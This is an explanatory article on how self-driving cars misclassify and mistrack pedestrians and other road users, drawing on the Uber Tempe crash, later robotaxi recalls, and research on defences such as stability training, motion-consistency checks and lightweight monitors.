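On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 72 kilometres an hour hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety operator was behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did in the seconds before the crash.

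If the car was in the middle of its lane, the woman covered about 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds before the impact, which is a normal walking pace. Her appearance and placement were less usual, since she had a bicycle at her side and was about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. It was dark, but there were street lights.

Uber's software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", and predicted each object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from the pedestrian's speed if the classification stayed the same. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's past positions.

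| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from LiDAR, as are all later classes) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and other | Changes between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
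| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar detected the pedestrian when the car was about 107 metres away, and the software tracked her until the impact. But each time the software reclassified her, it lost the past positions that would have shown her walking steadily towards the car's lane.

At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the pedestrian in the same class long enough to use her recent positions. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because it classified her as a vehicle the first time and a bicycle the second. The NTSB attributes the wrong predictions to these misclassifications, the loss of her earlier positions, and the software's lack of a goal for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

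The prediction at 1.5 seconds was especially harmful because the software treated her as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds that plan was no longer possible.

By then it was also too late to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and the brakes could reach that only gradually, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. Based on its recorded speeds, it was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before impact and 28 metres away at 1.5 seconds. A correct forecast at 2.5 seconds would have left just enough room if the car had reacted almost immediately.

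The investigators did not establish how much the bicycle contributed to the misclassification. In one passage, they say the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere, they write that the software could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to cross there, which would explain why it predicted her path wrongly but not why it misclassified her. Nobody appears to have replayed the car's approach without the bicycle, which would have helped to separate the bicycle's effect from that of the missing crosswalk.

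### What else failed in Tempe

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. When the delay ended, the car could not avoid the collision within the software's braking limits. Uber had designed the software to sound an alert and slow the car gradually in that situation, instead of braking as hard as possible to soften the impact.

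The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it detected the emergency, and the brakes had responded at once, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h.

The Volvo that Uber had converted also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed, so the results probably overstate how well the system would have performed.

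The operator could have prevented the crash too. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact. In a police test at the site, an officer driving the same car slowly could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 194 metres away.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In its findings, the agency treated the perception failure as a limitation that Uber should have expected and managed.

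Uber later replayed the crash in simulation with newer software, which kept an object's history when its class changed. This version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. But Uber had also changed how the software predicted crossings, combined sensor readings and handled emergencies, so the replay can't show which change caused the improvement.

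### Waymo and the pickup towed backwards

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. According to the company's description, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle while driving straight ahead in a shared turn lane, where it shouldn't have been. Part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane, where the Waymo cars were driving.

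Waymo's crash reports to NHTSA list the collisions at 10:25 and 10:27 a.m., with speeds of 56 and 37 kilometres an hour. Neither report mentions injuries. The public copies leave out the exact date and the streets.

Waymo gave the technical explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, the form manufacturers use to describe a defect. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned sharply to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck. Waymo said that in this rare situation the software could wrongly predict where the towed vehicle would go next.

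A pickup towed at an angle is hard to predict because most vehicles travel roughly in the direction they point, and most trailers follow the vehicle that pulls them. If the pickup moves at 10 metres a second but points 10 degrees away from its direction of travel, software that assumes it moves where it points will misplace it sideways by another 1.7 metres for every second of the forecast. Software that predicts it will swing in behind the tow truck will also predict that the next lane is about to clear. Waymo's description is consistent with either mistake.

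Neither the filing nor NHTSA's letter about the recall mentions a wrong heading in the detected box. The detector may have measured the pickup's angle correctly, and a later stage may have made a wrong prediction from it. If so, the pickup's placement and movement caused a prediction error rather than a perception error.

The error probably came from the software the two cars shared. Random sensor noise would be unlikely to cause the same failure in two cars two minutes apart, and one car was heading south when it approached the pickup while the other was heading east. Waymo had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024, about a month before it filed the recall.

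### The articulated bus

In March 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 16 kilometres an hour. The bus had pulled out from a stop ahead of the car and then stopped. Cruise recalled 300 cars in April.

According to Cruise, the car had detected both sections of the bus and recognized that they were connected. The rear section then hid the front one. The software kept predicting the hidden front section's movement and predicted that the rear section would follow it, even though the sensors detected the rear section slowing down. The car braked too late.

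The software kept predicting the movement of a part of the bus that the car couldn't see, and it relied on that prediction over its measurement of the part the car was about to hit. Continuing to predict hidden objects usually helps. The bus's length and joint mattered, but Cruise didn't report that the software had got the bus's size wrong.

Cruise's explanation is specific enough to be useful, and the company had little reason to invent such an embarrassing mistake. But unlike the Tempe report, it didn't include a timeline of what the software detected and predicted, so outsiders can't check how long the error lasted or how much earlier the car should have braked.

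### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres an hour, before it stopped again.

Cruise recalled 950 cars that November. In its filing, it blamed its collision detection software, which could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise's lawyers hired the consultancy Exponent, whose engineers found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. One of the car's side cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

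The car misjudged what kind of collision had occurred and was not tracking the woman, who was partly underneath it. She did nothing to cause either error, but her position was extremely unusual, and a detector trained mainly on upright pedestrians is unlikely to recognize a pair of legs beside a wheel. Cruise had designed the car to pull over after a minor collision, so the perception errors led to further injury. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, before the recall, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the dragging.

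Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, issued a recall in May 2025 after a milder case in San Francisco. A Zoox vehicle had braked to give way when an electric scooter rider ran into it and fell beside it. The vehicle then started moving and finished its turn, without touching the rider again. Zoox's software update improved the tracking of people very close to the vehicle. Of the recalls discussed here, this one comes closest to an explicit fix for a problem with tracking a person.

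### Kangaroos and a balancing cyclist

In 2017, managers at Volvo's Australian branch told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that kangaroos were causing errors in the company's animal detection system. The system used the ground as a reference for distance, so a kangaroo in mid-hop looked further away than it was and then seemed to come closer when it landed. The formula for lifted feet predicts this error for a single camera.

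The kangaroo case is the only one of these in which movement alone produced a clear position error. Volvo described a problem it had encountered during development, not a crash. The explanation is physically sound, but Volvo published no measurements, so the size and duration of the error are unknown.

In 2015, a cyclist posted an online account of meeting a Google test car at a junction in Austin, Texas. The car had arrived just before him, so he stopped and balanced with both feet on the pedals, which riders do by rocking slightly backwards and forwards. He said the car set off several times and stopped again whenever he moved forward a little. This went on for about two minutes.

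Google's sensors may have measured the cyclist's movement accurately. If he rolled forward 10 centimetres in a fifth of a second, his speed was 0.5 metres a second, which might also be the speed of a cyclist just setting off. Waiting would then be the right precaution. Without the car's data, nobody can tell whether the software misread his speed, overestimated how far he would go or followed a strict rule about giving way.

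### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Recent recall documents seldom mention a perception error involving a road user. In a May 2025 letter about 1,212 Waymo systems, NHTSA (2025) described software that could let cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Thin barriers return few laser points, so the cars may plausibly have missed them, but NHTSA described only the collisions. Waymo also issued a recall in June 2024 over collisions with poles. According to its filing with NHTSA, the remedy combined new software with a new map, so the remedy alone does not show whether the cars failed to detect the poles or misjudged where the drivable road ended.

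Investigators often group these possibilities together. In 2024, for example, NHTSA opened an evaluation of Waymo's fifth-generation system to examine how well it detected and responded to traffic control devices and how well it avoided stationary and "semi-stationary" objects and vehicles.

Other filings point clearly to a bad decision. In December 2025, Waymo described cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. These cars had evidently detected the bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links their driving on to features meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar problem on flooded roads, where the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down but didn't stop.

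According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026), Waymo's cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the zone, or both. The second cause is a recognition error, but it involves a place marked by cones and signs, and the report doesn't list the movement of workers or vehicles as a cause.

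### Police who block or direct traffic

In November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls on the same day. Each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned Waymo's cars entering closed freeway lanes, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None led to a collision.

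In one freeway incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, explains that a patrol car does this by zigzagging slowly across all the lanes with its lights on. The robotaxi went onto the shoulder to get past before the police blocked it. This maneuver suggests that the software had detected the patrol car. It may have tracked the zigzag accurately without recognizing it as an instruction to stay behind.

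The other recall concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The two accounts suggest that the car stopped for the officer, lost sight of them and moved off.

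Published accounts of the filing don't show whether perception or response was at fault. The software may have deleted the officer's track after too many frames without a detection, as trackers normally do, or it may have kept the track but discarded the instruction to wait. Either way, the missing detection was not in itself a malfunction, because no sensor can detect an officer through a truck. A human driver would remember being told to wait. Waymo said it wanted to strengthen how its cars navigate these intersections, which describes a change in response. It had finished the software update by 6 November.

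The problem extends beyond one company's hand-signal software. In a letter, NHTSA described a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, including by driving straight into active emergency scenes. Officers at such scenes stand in the middle of the road, walk between vehicles and wave traffic through red lights. This makes them an obvious group to study for perception errors caused by placement, but the letter doesn't separate those from errors of judgement.

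Claims Journal reports that NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's findings could provide the first public timeline since the Tempe crash of how a self-driving car's software interpreted a pedestrian before hitting them.

### How often, and whether on purpose

These cases show that unusual placement, appearance or movement can contribute to errors in cars on public roads, but they can't show how often, because an error usually enters the record only if it leads to a crash, complaint or recall. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Nobody has published how many other pedestrians on that route the software reclassified from moment to moment while the car drove past them safely.

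It is hard to identify perception errors from crash counts. The NTSB lists 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. Some of those rear-end crashes could have happened after the test car misjudged a pedestrian and braked needlessly, but the list doesn't give the reason for any braking. In another case, the test car hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane, and the list doesn't give a cause for that either.

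Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, conclude that perception and classification errors are the main type of technical failure. They base this on crash reports to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and on reports to California from 2020 to 2023 of disengagements, when a test car's self-driving mode was switched off. Companies write both kinds of report and have wide freedom in how they describe a cause. The paper also dates the Tempe crash to October instead of March, which is a reason for some caution about its reading of the records. Even if the conclusion is right, it covers errors from glare, rain and poor training data as well as those caused by road users.

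Recall filings have a different bias, toward errors that repeat under recognizable conditions, such as a pickup being towed at an angle, because a company files a recall when it has identified a defect it can describe. An identity swap between two pedestrians that made a car brake for no reason would probably never lead to a recall. None of the cases above involved a reported identity swap, but this is weak evidence that such swaps are rare.

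These cases also show no sign that anyone was trying to cause a perception error. Records sometimes include open hostility, such as the two of Uber's 37 incidents in which a passing pedestrian vandalized a stopped test car. Such damage is easy to report, but someone who slowed down beside another pedestrian to confuse the tracker would appear in a crash report, if at all, as a person walking.

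## Defences and how they were tested

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, which fixed one known fault. Researchers have proposed more general defences at every stage from the detector to the planner, but have seldom tested them against people whose movement alone causes an error.

| Where the defence acts | What it does | What researchers tested it on | Did an adversary know the defence? |
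|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Steadies the boxes from frame to frame | Recorded traffic | No |
| Tracker | Bridges gaps and matches people more reliably | Recorded traffic, and people who changed speed on purpose | Only in simulation, and only for SORT |
| Cross-check | Compares an object's class or body parts with its track | Altered images, screens and projectors | Yes |
| Monitor | Compares the object list with LiDAR points and physical limits | Errors added to simulated and recorded data | No |
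| Runtime rule | Flags suspicious sequences, such as rapid class changes | Video and LiDAR data | No |
| Planner | Drives more cautiously when perception is unreliable | Errors added to simulated driving | No |

### Training the detector to be steady

Wang and colleagues, who designed the Stability Index, also developed a training method called prediction consistency learning. It penalises a detector when its errors change from one frame to another:

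1. The training program takes two frames from the same recording, up to a set number of frames apart.
2. It flips, rotates and rescales each frame differently.
3. The detector finds the objects in both frames, and the program reverses the flips and other changes in the resulting boxes.
4. The program compares each box with the hand-labelled one to get the errors in confidence, position, size and heading.
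5. It penalises the detector for any difference between the two sets of errors for the same object.

The detector also keeps its usual penalty for incorrect predictions. Without that penalty, a detector that placed every pedestrian 30 centimetres too far left in every frame would score perfectly.

The team gave the CenterPoint detector brief extra training with this method. Accuracy here means Waymo's heading-weighted average precision. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

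| Training | Vehicles: accuracy, stability | Pedestrians: accuracy, stability | Cyclists: accuracy, stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 73.7, 80.5 | 69.5, 68.4 | 71.0, 68.4 |
| Two versions of the same frame | 75.6, 85.4 | 70.2, 71.9 | 70.9, 68.8 |
| Frames up to 16 apart | 74.5, 86.0 | 67.8, 73.1 | 70.3, 69.2 |

Extra training without the new penalty changed almost nothing, so the penalty caused the improvement. But most of the gain came from pairs made from a single frame, in which nobody had moved. The detector mainly learned to produce the same output when a scene is flipped, rotated or rescaled. Comparing frames up to 1.6 seconds apart added only 1.3 points of stability for pedestrians, and accuracy on pedestrians fell below the original detector's. Wang and colleagues suggest that objects can look too different in frames that far apart. This is especially likely for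 pedestrians, whose outlines change with every step.

The method works best against flicker. When the team penalised only changes in confidence, overall stability for vehicles rose from 80.9 to 84.0. Penalising only changes in heading raised the heading score only slightly, from 93.6 to 93.9. The team ran this comparison only for vehicles, although pedestrians had the least stable headings. The method adds no computation in the car because all the extra work happens in training.

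Merging several LiDAR scans also helps, although it leaves a smear behind moving people. With four scans instead of one, CenterPoint's stability score for pedestrians rose from 68.4 to 71.7 and its accuracy from 69.5 to 75.4. A second detector, PV R-CNN, improved from 70.2 to 75.3 in stability and from 75.8 to 81.1 in accuracy. These scores are averages over all pedestrians, most of whom presumably stood still or walked steadily, so someone who turns back halfway across the road might benefit less. Merging scans also requires heavy computing in the car.

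Camera systems can use past frames in a similar way. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* presents OccLinker, an add-on for networks that label small cells of space. It corrects the network's output by comparing the current image with recent ones. In one example, a network that processed frames separately lost a pedestrian behind a tree, and OccLinker restored the missing cells. An older network that used past frames still drew the pedestrian incompletely, because old frames can add noise as well as information. OccLinker raised the consistency score for moving objects by 2.3 points on one network and 2.9 on another, and added about 0.01 seconds per frame.

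### Bridging gaps

Taherin and colleagues filled gaps in confirmed tracks with predicted boxes for at most two frames. Their video had five labelled frames a second, so two frames covered 0.4 seconds. Longer gaps, of 1 and 1.6 seconds, lowered accuracy. The researchers advise treating the limit as a length of time, not a number of frames. On a camera running at 30 frames a second, two frames would cover only 0.07 seconds.

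Bounding boxes from earlier frames quickly become inaccurate in traffic. When the team ran the detector on every second frame and reused its last boxes in between, average precision fell from 0.609 to 0.523. Part of the drop came from new objects appearing in the skipped frames. The team's own system, which predicted where the boxes would move and chose which frames to skip, scored 0.564 while skipping about 40 per cent of frames.

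Bridging doesn't help with a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van, because the tracker has no confirmed track for her yet. It can also create phantom objects. Suppose a woman walks behind a parked van at 1.5 metres a second, towards the road, and turns back while hidden. A tracker that keeps her track for half a second moves it 0.75 metres towards the road, but one that keeps it for two seconds moves it 3 metres, which can put a phantom pedestrian in front of the car. The Cruise car that hit the articulated bus made a related mistake.

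Deleting tracks early makes the car stop accounting for people who really are behind the van. One compromise is to keep the track but widen its range of possible positions over time, so that the planner allows for someone in the area without treating her as still walking towards the road.

### The smoothing trade-off

The Toronto team had to compromise between a filter that suppresses jitter and one that reacts quickly. The table shows this trade-off for three versions of the example filter from the section on tracking mathematics. As before, each detection has a random position error of about 10 centimetres, and the woman is moving at 1.5 metres a second when she turns round. The figures for the turn leave out the random error.

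| Filter | Share of each position difference corrected | Speed change per metre of difference | Typical speed error, steady walking | Time to register the new direction | Largest prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 6 m/s | 0.71 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.30 m |
| Example | 50% | 2 m/s | 0.24 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.39 m |
| Smooth | 30% | 0.5 m/s | 0.07 m/s | 0.6 s | 0.66 m |

The fast filter follows the turn almost at once, but it often estimates that someone standing still is moving at 0.7 metres a second. Over a two-second prediction, that error would place a person waiting at the kerb 1.4 metres into the road. The smooth filter reduces this false movement to 14 centimetres, but it takes 0.6 seconds after a turn to register the right direction.

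Smoothing can turn a brief speed error into a lost track. Three tenths of a second after the woman turns, the smooth filter predicts a position 0.61 metres from her, just outside the Toronto tracker's gate of 0.6 metres. The tracker would then start a new track for her and continue the old one in the wrong direction.

No single filter setting suits both people who wait and people who turn. A steadier detector eases the problem, because halving the random error in the detections also halves the speed error and lets engineers choose a filter that responds faster.

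### Several predictions at once

A tracker can also make several predictions and favour whichever fits the new detections best. Suppose it allows for the woman either still walking or having just stopped, and initially gives the stop a probability of 5 per cent. If she has stopped, the first detection is 15 centimetres from where a walker would be, and the second is 30 centimetres from it. With the same random error of 10 centimetres, the probability of a stop rises to 14 per cent after one frame and 94 per cent after two. At that point the example filter would still estimate her speed at 0.8 metres a second.

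Detection errors can also mislead this method. If the pedestrian keeps walking but two detections in a row place her 20 centimetres too far back, the tracker calculates a 61 per cent probability that she has stopped. Each additional movement the tracker considers, such as a turn or a sprint, is another that it can mistake random errors for. The AdvTraj study didn't test this method against deliberate changes of speed.

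Matching people by appearance has been tested in this way. StrongSORT, which uses this method, did well in the car park but poorly in simulation, where both figures looked identical. Groups in similar clothes, such as schoolchildren in uniform or road workers, therefore remain a concern. Nobody appears to have published such a test of matching by 3D position.

### Checking that a person moves like one

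Other defences check the output of the detector and tracker for contradictions, without changing either. PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues presented in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023), checks whether an object's class fits its movement. A small neural network estimates the class from only the position, height and width of the object's box in successive camera images. If this class differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

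The idea works because different types of road user move differently through the image. A car ahead tends to stay near the centre, while a pedestrian on the pavement drifts towards the edge as the self-driving car approaches. A tall, narrow bounding box also suggests a person.

The team tested PercepGuard on patterns that made a detector classify a car as a person. The table shows the percentage of successful deceptions that PercepGuard detected. In the simulated tests, it also received the self-driving car's speed and the car's speed relative to the object.

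| Data | Attacker | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | Unaware of PercepGuard | 99.6–100% |
| Recorded traffic | Aware, small pattern | 98.7% |
| Recorded traffic | Aware, large pattern | 85.7% |
| Simulation | Aware, deceives the camera | 99.4% |
| Simulation | Aware, deceives camera and LiDAR | 97.9% |
| Simulation | Aware, deceives camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Simulation | Aware, deceives all three | 72.7% |

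The paper's summary gives a detection rate and a false alarm rate that come from different tests. The detection rate, 99 per cent against attackers who know the defence, comes from the simulation, where the false alarm rate was 8 per cent. The summary instead gives the 5 per cent false alarm rate measured on recorded traffic.

In tests on real roads, the team mounted a screen on a truck or projected images onto it. PercepGuard detected 43 of the 45 deceptions. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at about 3 kilometres an hour, which is also a reasonable speed for a pedestrian.

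The network's reaction time is less certain. Man and colleagues found that five frames were enough for a decision and calculated that this would take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their recordings had only five frames a second, so five frames covered most of a second. A pedestrian walks about 1.2 metres in that time, but only 20 centimetres in five frames at the higher rate. With so little movement between frames, the network might need more than five to tell road users apart.

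### People who move unusually

PercepGuard learns what normal movement looks like from recorded traffic, so it may raise an alarm about a runner or a skater whom the detector has classified correctly. The 5 per cent false alarm rate covers all kinds of road user, and the team doesn't break it down by how people moved. If one pedestrian in 50 moved unusually, the software could flag all the unusual movers and still have an overall rate of 5 per cent.

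Unusual vehicle movements can also cause false alarms. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), a later study with some of the same researchers, gives the example of a driver who starts to change lanes and then swerves back.

When the alarm is raised, Man and colleagues recommend reporting an anomaly to the planner rather than having the planner ignore the object. This is essential for safety because a car that discarded every "person" who moved strangely would be most likely to discard someone who was running, stumbling or falling.

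A similar check might have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software repeatedly classified a woman moving at walking pace as a vehicle. But the bicycle beside her widened her outline, which could have misled the check too.

PercepGuard does not protect against identity swaps. After the tracks of two pedestrians are swapped, each track still has a pedestrian's class and moves at a pedestrian's speed. Muller and colleagues tested PercepGuard on altered images that moved an object's tracked box sideways, as if the object were changing lanes. PercepGuard detected none of these attacks, because the false movement was normal for the object's class.

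### Matching bodies to boxes

VOGUES, the system in the 2024 study, looks for parts of objects instead. Separate neural networks find a pedestrian's head, torso and limbs, or a vehicle's wheels and bumpers, and the software draws a box around each set of parts. It then tries to match each of these boxes with one tracked box of the same class, with an overlap of at least 0.5. It raises an alarm if any set of parts or any tracked box has no match. Another network checks that the parts move naturally over time.

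Muller and colleagues tested VOGUES on images altered to move boxes, delete them or change their class. It detected 99.5 per cent of attacks involving pedestrians and all of those involving vehicles. In real trials with projectors and screens, it detected every attack on pedestrians and about 91 per cent of those on vehicles. The pedestrian trials used a surveillance camera at a building entrance, which has an easier view than a moving car on a busy street.

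The false alarm rate was 1.8 per cent in driving scenes and 3.0 per cent in the surveillance images. The paper also gives an overall rate of 3.3 per cent, but an overall rate can't be higher than both of the rates it combines, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

Some of these false alarms revealed ordinary errors. The team counted every alarm in those scenes as false because nobody was attacking the system. But in about 8 per cent of cases, the detector or tracker had made a mistake, such as missing a motion-blurred object that VOGUES had found, and the software had correctly reported flicker.

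Attackers who knew about VOGUES had to make the alterations about 50 per cent stronger. When the researchers simulated a projector with unlimited brightness that could reach only realistic surfaces, about 85 per cent of attacks still worked. With a real projector that cost about 200 dollars, VOGUES detected all the attacks. The researchers estimate that a projector bright enough to succeed at night would cost about 13,000 dollars, so part of the protection comes from the price of the equipment.

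None of these tests included a pedestrian who only slows down. If two people swap tracks, bodies and boxes still match one to one, so the pairing step detects no mismatch. VOGUES also needs to see body parts that are hidden when people stand close together or behind a wall, and the team found that partly hidden objects could cause false alarms.

*PhySense*, a later defence by Yu, Li and colleagues, also targets physical attacks that mislead perception. It combines several kinds of reasoning to detect misclassified objects in real time.

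### A simple monitor beside the main system

Checks that rely on large neural networks can fail in the same ways as the system they check. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that uses simpler calculations. It divides the ground around the car into cells 0.5 metres wide, marks those that contain LiDAR points from obstacles, and compares them with the car's list of detected objects. A marked cell that no listed object covers suggests that the car has missed something, such as a pedestrian. If a listed object covers no marked cells, it may not be there.

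The monitor also checks whether each object's motion is physically possible. It raises an alarm if an object accelerates or brakes at more than 7 m/s², turns by more than 90 degrees in 0.2 seconds, or appears somewhere it couldn't have reached at its previous speed. All three limits allow for measurement error.

The team took correct object lists from the CARLA driving simulator, in scenes with crossing pedestrians and at a busy junction, and added errors to them. They wanted to detect position errors of 1 metre, enough to put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb, and speed errors of 3 metres a second.

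| Error | Smallest size detected reliably |
|---|---|
| Lasting position error, cells 0.5 m wide | 0.7 m |
| Lasting position error, cells 0.2 m wide | 0.4 m |
| Brief speed error | 2 m/s |
| Lasting speed error | 6 m/s |

The motion check had a false alarm rate of under 0.5 per cent, and the LiDAR check raised no false alarms until position noise exceeded 0.3 metres. Together, the two checks took about 31 milliseconds on a small processor of the kind that can meet car safety standards. Tests with real LiDAR recordings gave similar results for position errors.

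The limits suit vehicles better than pedestrians. If the car lists a woman walking at 1.5 metres a second as standing still, the speed error is too small to detect. The LiDAR check is reliable only when the car lists someone as farther away than they are. Buerkle and colleagues consider the opposite error less serious, because a car that lists someone as closer will usually drive more carefully. The monitor doesn't check classes, and it can miss a swap between people standing close together, since each track then jumps only a short distance.

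A real change of direction might trigger a false alarm. When the woman turns round, the example filter's heading changes by 180 degrees between two frames, well over the limit. Radar could in principle provide a similar independent check, but a weak one for people crossing in front of the car.

### Rules that flag flicker

Engineers can also write short pieces of code that check a model's input and output for things that should never happen, such as an object in a video rapidly changing class, and report a possible error. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) call these checks model assertions in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. The assertions found errors that the model had made with high confidence, which a monitor based on the model's own uncertainty would miss.

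Such a rule might report any object whose class changes twice within two seconds. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software changed the woman's class from vehicle to other 5.2 seconds before impact and back to vehicle at 4.2 seconds. The rule would have fired at the second change, when the car was about 80 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop. A rule that required a third change would still have fired at least 2.7 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 50 metres away.

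This doesn't show that the rule would have prevented the crash. The planner would have needed a safe response to the warning, and nobody has published how often the rule would have fired on Uber's earlier drives along that route. If it had fired every few minutes, engineers might have suppressed it, just as they delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

Temporal logic makes rules like this more precise. It is a formal language for statements about sequences, with terms such as "always", "next" and "until". In words, a rule against flicker might be:

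always: if pedestrian 7 is in the list with a score above 0.7, then pedestrian 7 stays in the list for the next five frames, unless she leaves the sensors' view

A program can check hours of recordings for detections that are inconsistent from frame to frame, without hand-drawn boxes. When a pedestrian disappears from the detections, however, the software has difficulty working out whether a van has hidden her or the detector has missed her. Because the rules check only consistency, they also don't catch a pedestrian the detector never finds, or a man with a handcart whom it labels a vehicle in every frame.

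Kang and colleagues also used the flagged examples to choose new training data, which cut labelling costs by up to 40 per cent compared with choosing examples by uncertainty. This may be the more useful application for rare movements, because a rule that gives too many warnings to be used for controlling a moving car can still help engineers find recordings of people who crouch, turn back or walk in tight groups.

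### What the planner does with a warning

The planner can reduce the harm from errors that remain. A basic precaution is to treat anything solid in the road as an obstacle, whatever its class. That isn't enough on its own, because Uber's software kept the unclassified woman in the list but assumed she wouldn't move. The planner also needs a forecast that works without a class, such as assuming that something moving towards the lane will keep moving. However, this makes the car brake more for things that don't matter, such as a drifting plastic bag.

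Buerkle and colleagues suggest that when a monitor raises an alarm about a wrong position or speed, the planner should assume the worst about the uncertain value. If the car is unsure whether a pedestrian at the kerb is walking or waiting, it plans as if she were walking into the road. Muller and colleagues propose that the car drive more cautiously after one isolated alarm and hand control to a human driver after several in a row. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it would have to slow down further or stop.

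The false alarm rate limits how strongly a car can respond to each alarm. Suppose a car passes 1,000 pedestrians a day and a check wrongly flags 5 per cent of them. If the car slows from 40 to 30 kilometres an hour for 50 metres each time, it loses about 1.5 seconds per alarm, or 75 seconds a day. That delay would probably be acceptable, but 50 emergency stops a day would not be acceptable to passengers or drivers behind.

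Waiting for more evidence before braking hard reduces needless stops, but flicker makes the wait longer. The average wait calculated earlier was almost five frames. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and processing 10 frames a second covers nearly 7 metres in that time. Braking gently from the first detection, then hard once the software has confirmed the person, recovers part of that distance.

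Slowing down whenever detections become unstable reduced collisions in the simulated highway tests described earlier, and few other defences have a measured effect on crashes. The researchers didn't test this defence against someone who knew the rule and made detections unstable just to slow the car. That person would gain little, though, since any pedestrian can already stop a cautious car by stepping into the road.
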